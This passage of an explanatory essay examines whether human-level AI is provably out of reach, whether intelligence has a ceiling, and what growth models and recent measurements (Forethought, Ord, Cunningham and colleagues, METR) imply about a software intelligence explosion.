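where |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. The first term on the right is the score from picking behaviours at random. The second is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. This is a very low bar. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, guessing scores 1 per cent, and 1.1 per cent might be enough. Ingenia also only has to succeed with a small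 probability.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can always do it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* (polynomial time). A method that needs 2^*n* steps, which grows faster than any fixed power, would take a computer doing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years at *n* = 100.

The proof works by contradiction. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and is promised that either a small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable to tell which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on these examples and test the resulting algorithm on new ones. The first case would be true if the algorithm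 beat chance, and the second if it kept failing. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist and that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy".

#### Where the proof goes wrong

Ingenia's method only has to learn from data about people, but the proof applies it to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this mismatch as the central flaw. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the patterns that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

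Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those images more than a decade ago. The same reasoning would even imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than mid-grey is intractable.

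Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A record of people's chess moves, for example, reflects the rules of chess. A learning method can have an inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency to find certain kinds of structure. It may then succeed on a particular kind of data, even though no method succeeds on all kinds.

Pointing out that people can carry out nearly any algorithm, including ciphers whose output looks random, may not repair the proof. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and a record that included their working might make the algorithm easy to learn. If the record instead left out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the output, but this would tell us little about learning to be intelligent.

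These objections seem to refute the claim that human-like AI is provably out of reach. The proof still shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, but computer scientists already knew a result of this kind. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour *is* learnable, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable needs some reason to think there is a feasible way to find it.

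Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from our own existence. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced beings with human-level language. If the intractability proof implies that no physical process could do this in a feasible time, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or the proof's assumptions are false. A believer in the proof could accept the unlikely event, since observers only find themselves where it has happened. But the proof is a weak reason to accept something so unlikely, because it does not deal specifically with human behaviour.

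### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Arguments from computational difficulty rest on conjectures, and one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, failed in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted this by finding an algorithm that takes roughly *exp(n/√log n)* steps.

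This makes 3-SAT easier than most experts believed, but still hard. For 1,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 380, which means about 10^165 steps. P versus NP, the question of whether problems like 3-SAT have any polynomial-time solution, remains open.

The refutation removes the support for any argument that uses the hypothesis to show that a task would take exponential time and is therefore beyond AI. It does not affect Lucas and Penrose's argument, which is about what computers can do with unlimited time, or Landgrebe and Smith's, which is about modelling. It also does not break the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, which relies on the weaker assumption that no polynomial-time method, even one that uses randomness, can solve all the problems in the class NP.

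But it does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' step from "intractable" to requiring "astronomical" resources. Their assumption rules out only polynomial time. A method that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps is not polynomial, yet at *n* = 100 it needs only about 20 trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in under six hours. At *n* = 10,000 it would be hopeless. To show that a task is infeasible in practice, one needs to know the growth rate and the size of the cases that matter.

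Even problems with no known fast solution can be manageable in practice. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes how better algorithms, machine learning and hardware help people tackle many of them. A delivery company, for example, can manage without a method that finds the perfect route through every possible map.

### How much room is there above us?

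François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its situation, so a better brain alone would soon run into the limits of its circumstances. A brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for long. He also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and that most of our problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions rather than in our heads.

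This is a good argument against expecting a program in an empty room to become all-powerful. It is a weaker argument for a ceiling, because an AI can also learn from its surroundings. Chalmers answered similar objections about bodies and culture by noting that designers can give an AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. Today's models already learn from much of what humanity has written. The brain also matters a great deal when the surroundings are the same, since a chimpanzee raised like a human child will not become a scholar.

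Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But we face only some of those problems, and as Guerzhoy notes in reply to van Rooij and colleagues, a method can have an inductive bias that suits them.

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do. Kelly also saw no reason to think intelligence could grow without limit when other physical quantities cannot.

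Kelly is probably right that no single number captures intelligence. But a machine that beat the best people at chemistry, law, programming and every other kind of intellectual work would be superintelligent however we weighted those abilities. When Daniel Dennett worried that any human measure of intelligence would be biased towards humans, Chalmers similarly replied that even a biased measure captures something people care about, so a machine that scored far above us on it would still matter.

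Because intelligence has no single scale, we have to look for ceilings one ability at a time. Chalmers's version of the argument based on separate abilities requires that enough programming skill guarantee any chosen level of the other abilities we care about. If one of those abilities has a ceiling, no amount of programming skill can guarantee a level above it.

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, raised the further problem that more speed does not automatically mean more intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. If a simulated society and everything around it ran a thousand times faster, its members would think the same thoughts in the same order and notice no difference, so it would seem odd to call them more intelligent. But if only the thinkers sped up, they would have more time to consider each move and would look smarter from outside.

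Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms as far as possible, then stipulating which counts as greater intelligence. For most practical purposes, this definition matters little. Someone competing for a patent against a machine that does a year's work in an hour would lose even if the machine's ideas were no better.

Hutter's own work also shows why a ceiling need not be low. In 2007, he and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by adding up its expected rewards across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. The weights total at most 1, as does the reward in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. The best possible agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, is not computable. The limit of 1 doesn't show how close people are to it.

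### Some tasks do have ceilings

No superintelligence could beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play guarantees a draw. Forecasting a chaotic system, in which small differences grow quickly, also has a limit, but a less absolute one.

Suppose that errors in a forecast double every two days. If a forecaster makes the initial measurements *k* times more precise, the forecast stays useful for an extra *2 × log₂ k* days. Measurements a thousand times more precise add only about twenty days, and measurements a million times more precise add about forty. Adding a whole year would take about 10^55 times more precision. A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the model, but could not change the doubling time, which is a property of the system.

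Such a ceiling may matter less than it seems to. An AI that could not predict a chaotic system might still find ways to control it, or to make the prediction unnecessary. For example, a builder can design a roof to survive the next storm without knowing when it will come.

Some limits on machine intelligence are mathematical. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that the theory of computation accurately measures how hard it is to discover proofs, which would limit mathematical AI. But the theory classifies general problems by their hardest cases, and the theorems that mathematicians care about may be much easier. Human mathematicians also face the same difficulty, and a machine found the refutation of the Exponential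 Time Hypothesis, which specialists had missed.

### What a ceiling would need in order to prevent superintelligence

A ceiling on machine intelligence could be a million times above the human level. It would prevent superintelligence only if it were close to our level, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. Even Drew McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence was possible, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. We are the first species on Earth to build a civilisation, so we may not be far above that minimum.

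The ceiling would also have to cover nearly all intellectual work, since a limit on weather forecasting does not hold back chemistry or law. It would have to rule out speed and collective superintelligence as well as quality superintelligence, which would require a severe limit on hardware or on how much extra speed and copies can achieve.

The limit could instead apply to designers. Much greater intelligence may be possible, but human-level minds may be unable to create it, or every small change to a human-like design may make the design worse. Chalmers finds the second possibility unlikely because a mind can vary in so many ways, and because designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design without improving at every step along the way. These are reasons to doubt such a limit, but they do not rule it out.

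Diminishing returns could also stall AI a little above the human level, with far greater intelligence still possible and nobody able to reach it.

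## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it die out?

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, better AI adds to the research effort, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists model this balance with equations, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which values to use in them.

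### The standard equation

The usual starting point is

*dA/dt = k × A^r*

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into that speed. If A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^r. Two of the cases Bostrom considered fit this equation, with r equal to 1 if recalcitrance stays constant and 0 if it rises in proportion to intelligence.

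Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Then A initially rises at the same speed for any exponent.

| Exponent | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| r = 1 | 2.72 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none, because A diverges at year 2 |

After one year, the largest figure is less than twice the smallest. The doubling times show the difference more clearly. With r = 0.5, the first three doublings take about 10, 14 and 20 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes just over 8 months. With r = 1.5, the first three take about 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

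Growth that would reach infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to literally become infinite. As with Bostrom's model of falling recalcitrance, the equation can matter even if it holds only for a limited time.

When self-improvement "dies out" in this sense, its percentage growth rate falls, but progress continues. With r = 0.5, for example, A keeps rising forever. Ord points out that diminishing returns can never stop progress completely in this equation, although they easily can in more flexible ones. We can therefore use the equation to judge whether progress accelerates, but not where a ceiling might be.

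### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research turns into better technology. Its central equation is

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

where L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at once make progress only twice as fast, because they repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β is 0.5, then once the technology is four times better, the same team improves it at half the original percentage rate.

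With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Jones argued that technology grew exponentially because the population kept growing too.

AI could change this because more efficient software means more researchers. Ord follows recent economic models in letting A stand for computational efficiency, which is how much work an AI system does with a given amount of compute. If AI does all the research, the available labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Jones's equation then becomes

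*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

If C stays fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. Harder ideas then lower it by 19 per cent. The growth rate ends up about 15 per cent higher than before the doubling, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.7 instead, the larger workforce still raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, but harder ideas lower it by 38 per cent. It ends up about 13 per cent lower than before the doubling, so the next one takes longer.

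In this derivation, the AI gets cheaper to run, so there are more copies of it, but it doesn't have to become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency or labour explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. However, the model also favours an explosion by assuming that all compute goes to running the researchers and none to their experiments.

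### What past software research suggests

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on whether doubling the research effort on a fixed number of chips makes AI algorithms at least twice as good. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical data to try to answer this question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagined AI systems that can do every task in AI research and asked what would happen if the amount of hardware then stayed the same. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not have to wait for new chip factories.

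The paper measures the returns to research as the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. It uses the letter r for these returns, but this r is not the exponent in the standard equation. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, the two are related by

*exponent = 2 − 1/returns*

Returns of 0.5 correspond to an exponent of 0, and returns of 2 to an exponent of 1.5. The two scales are easy to confuse because 1 is the threshold for acceleration on both, but it is the only value at which they agree.

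Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18, so progress is dying out. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months.

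Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Self-improvement speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

For real fields, Forethought relied mostly on estimates by the research group Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
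| Reinforcement learning (efficient use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought calculated the last figure itself, by comparing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. The paper warns against relying on this figure. Image recognition is the field most relevant to leading AI systems, but its plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes both fizzles and explosions. That estimate also measures the compute needed to *train* a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to *run* one.

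Forethought then adjusts the figures. Better training methods multiply with improvements developers make after training, which might raise the returns by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might plausibly double the returns again. The resulting best guess for the returns is 1 to 4, which the paper cuts to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing.

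These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the conclusion depends on them. If we take the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and apply only the cut for fixed hardware, which roughly halves it, the returns are about 0.7 and progress dies out. The paper calls a software explosion "at least decently likely", but adds that "we can't be confident either way".

If the returns turned out to be high, progress would be very fast. Suppose software takes one month to double when AI takes over the research, and the returns are 3. Each doubling then takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If the returns never fell, all the remaining doublings would fit into the first three months. The returns would have to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what software can do on fixed hardware.

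### Can research labour replace compute?

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from better hardware.

AI researchers need compute because they test their ideas by training models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. If a company gained a million extra AI researchers but no extra chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

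How much this bottleneck matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose a company has one unit of each, and its labour then grows a millionfold while its compute for experiments stays the same. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute, it grows a thousandfold. If it is their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the scarcer input, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour would make it fully double.

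There is little evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can swap researchers for experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. In a paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can learn from small experiments too. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A large AI workforce could also check experiments for bugs before running them, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or connecting models to tools.

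This reply works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If experiments have to grow along with the leading models, efficiency gains allow bigger experiments rather than more of them. Cunningham and colleagues list this as an open question. Forethought also worries that each new scale of hardware may have given past researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries, which would run out on fixed hardware.

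AI companies could find out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Until somebody publishes such results, both the thousandfold case and the case where effort barely doubles remain possible.

### Why the length of each cycle matters

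Training time is another bottleneck, because a leading model can take months to train. Forethought answers that efficiency gains can also shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, developers could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. According to the paper, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training times could approach zero and progress could become extremely fast.

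Ord shows that this is not enough for singular growth. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord therefore models self-improvement as a series of cycles. Each one takes a certain generation time and adds a certain amount to A. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
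2. The gains, added together, exceed every limit.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI systems take over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI systems twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many fit into 4 years.

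If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is very fast but only exponential growth. Computers are 32 times as fast as at the start after four years and 512 times as fast after five.

With such a lower limit on cycle time, A is finite on every date, even if the gains grow with each cycle. Only a finite number of cycles can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

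Even without a lower limit, generation times may shrink too slowly for growth to become singular. Suppose training runs take 2 months, 1 month, 20 days, 15 days and so on, with the *n*th run taking 2/*n* months. The times approach zero, but their total has no upper limit, so infinitely many runs can't fit into a finite time. Still, the first thousand runs would finish within 15 months, and the last of them would take about an hour and a half. Shorter training could therefore make progress extremely fast, as Forethought argues, without necessarily making growth singular, as Ord points out.

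Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord's simplest example is *dA/dt = A × log A*. This could describe a population of AI researchers in which each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, because they learn from each other. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. Few equations in continuous models give this kind of growth. In models where each cycle of improvement takes time, it is the normal result whenever doubling A more than doubles the gain from each cycle and the cycle time cannot fall to zero.

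Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on generation time. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. He therefore considers it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would start at its human-driven rate, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

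His analysis also limits what anyone can conclude from early data. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would still be finite on every date, though the early months might look like the start of singular growth. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence for an explosion, but they can't prove that one is under way, because the returns may change later.

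Chalmers worried that the argument for an explosion would fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. Ord's result is reassuring about the logarithmic scale. If growth is singular, meaning that a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, then the quantity's logarithm also reaches infinity by that date.

Whether improvement appears unlimited can depend on how it is measured. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent.

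### Is the feedback loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human staff or training compute. In their model, the strength of the feedback loop is the product of three numbers:

*returns to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability*

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1.

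They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the effect of better algorithms on capability, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The loop would then need to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself, though they add that the 9 per cent figure has been rising.

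Small changes in the inputs can reverse this conclusion. One of the estimates they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year rather than threefold. The returns would then be about 2.1 and each point would have to add only 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort now grows tenfold a year while efficiency only triples, the returns are below 0.5 and each point has to add about 32 per cent. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

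The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calibration implies that less than a doubling would be enough, so his much larger figure must depend on less favourable inputs.

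Naam's main reason for pessimism is that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. He is arguing that the returns to research are low. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) came to the opposite conclusion seven weeks later, partly because of measured acceleration at Anthropic. He now thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. He expects them to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

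The key question is how better AI affects research effort. Naam's figure applies to a loop in which people still do part of the work, whereas Patel's forecast applies once AI can do all of it. The part that people do slows the rest, so the last few improvements before full automation could add far more to research effort than the earlier ones. Today's figure is therefore a poor guide to how strong a fully automated loop would be, though limited compute could still slow such a loop.

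AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a different doubt in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that models are getting much better at every narrow task involved in building a leading model. But he expects what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called a "complexity brake" to counterbalance these gains, because the more complex a system becomes, the harder it is to improve as a whole.

Allen's evidence includes a study which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI, because patent counts don't measure how much each invention matters, and the number of human inventors could not double every few months. Lambert's own point about complex systems is stronger, because a model that is twice as good at each task is not necessarily twice as good overall.

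*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar loss in a mathematical model. Better AI could in principle make research more productive, but only part of this gain may survive the full development process. "Frontier hardening" also makes each further improvement harder as capability advances. For Lambert, then, the most important number is the share of the gains on separate tasks that carries through to the finished AI system. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a lower share would appear as a smaller effect of better AI on research effort.

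### An explosion that stops early

AI will probably help more with some parts of research than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. A spurt would end once the parts AI could not improve were holding back the others. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as fast.

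Even a short run of self-improvement could take AI past people. In Forethought's scenario, AI can already do all of AI research when the software loop begins, so it starts near the human level in at least that field. Suppose the first doubling of software takes a month and the returns are only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves 32-fold in ten months with no new chips, even though this is a fizzle by Forethought's definition.

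AI companies could use such a gain to run 32 times as many AI researchers, to run them faster, or to train a more capable model. Running more of them would be a step towards collective superintelligence, and running them faster would be a step towards speed superintelligence. Only training a more capable model would lead towards quality superintelligence, and a 32-fold gain in efficiency would not make a model 32 times as intelligent.

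Progress would not have to keep accelerating, either. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but otherwise leaves the course of progress unchanged. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade of human research. If people working alone would have needed twenty years to build a superintelligence, it would arrive in two.

Rapid progress might also continue after a software explosion ends. Forethought holds hardware constant to isolate the effect of software, but companies with more capable AI can earn more money and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in an extended version of their model. The economic loop would probably be slower than the software loop, but it could continue after software improvements become hard to find.

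For reasons like these, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that AI safety debates should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be superhuman in most or all, with or without an explosion.

The word "all" is the part of this forecast that growth models support least, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate even if the broad ones did not. Such narrow acceleration is most likely where AI can easily check its own results, as in mathematics and much of programming. An explosion that stopped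 early could leave AI far better than people at improving software but still worse than them at work where good answers are hard to recognise.

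## What do measurements of AI progress show so far?

By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet it still failed at much of the ordinary work of an AI company. There is also good evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research, but it is much less clear whether that speed-up will sustain itself.

### Better than the best mathematicians, worse than a competent engineer

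On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's model, Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

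*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that in September, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Together the agents worked about 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. Within this one field, that comes close to what Bostrom meant by a collective superintelligence. It is disputed how much the agents relied on human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

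These proofs leave little doubt that machines can exceed the best humans at some intellectual work. Superintelligence requires them to do so at nearly all intellectual work, and the evidence for that is mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on how agents perform in its own research. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). They completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

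METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern in its capability update of 20 November. For this update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on work that matters for AI research and development (R&D) (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the harder tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

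A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof or run a program. Developers can therefore reward a model for every success in training, and agents can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Nobody can check a new research direction this way, and learning whether it was a good choice may take months. This weakness matters for an intelligence explosion because choosing what to work on is part of AI research.

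### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate is 50 per cent. A horizon of 12 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, though the model may need much less time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude's horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. It also reports that the horizon of AI models in general now doubles about every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

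Claude's horizon grew about 22-fold in the first of those two years and eightfold in the second, but Claude may have progressed just as much in the second year. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Claude's horizon rose through most of that easier range in the first year.

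The problem of scale that Chalmers raised also appears in real data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Progress can therefore look exponential, steady or stalled depending on the measure. It is safer to ask whether the trends on several different measures changed at about the same time.

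METR also began to run out of hard tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could say only that the horizon of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours. The November update therefore added far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

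Performance on tests may also be a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two, using data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. Naam measures the length of tasks that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best model of early September, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. The gap is 33-fold when he compares the same model on both measures. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

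The 26.7-hour figure is reconstructed from general ability scores, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even if such problems accounted for a factor of ten, AI would still handle tasks at work only about a third as long as the extrapolation suggests. Naam is probably right that the time horizon greatly overstates how much ordinary work people can delegate to an AI system without supervision, but it could still be a fair guide to how fast AI is improving at well-specified tasks.

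### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these tests measures whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR needed data from inside a company to study that, and Anthropic agreed to provide it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's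 systems or its unreleased models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
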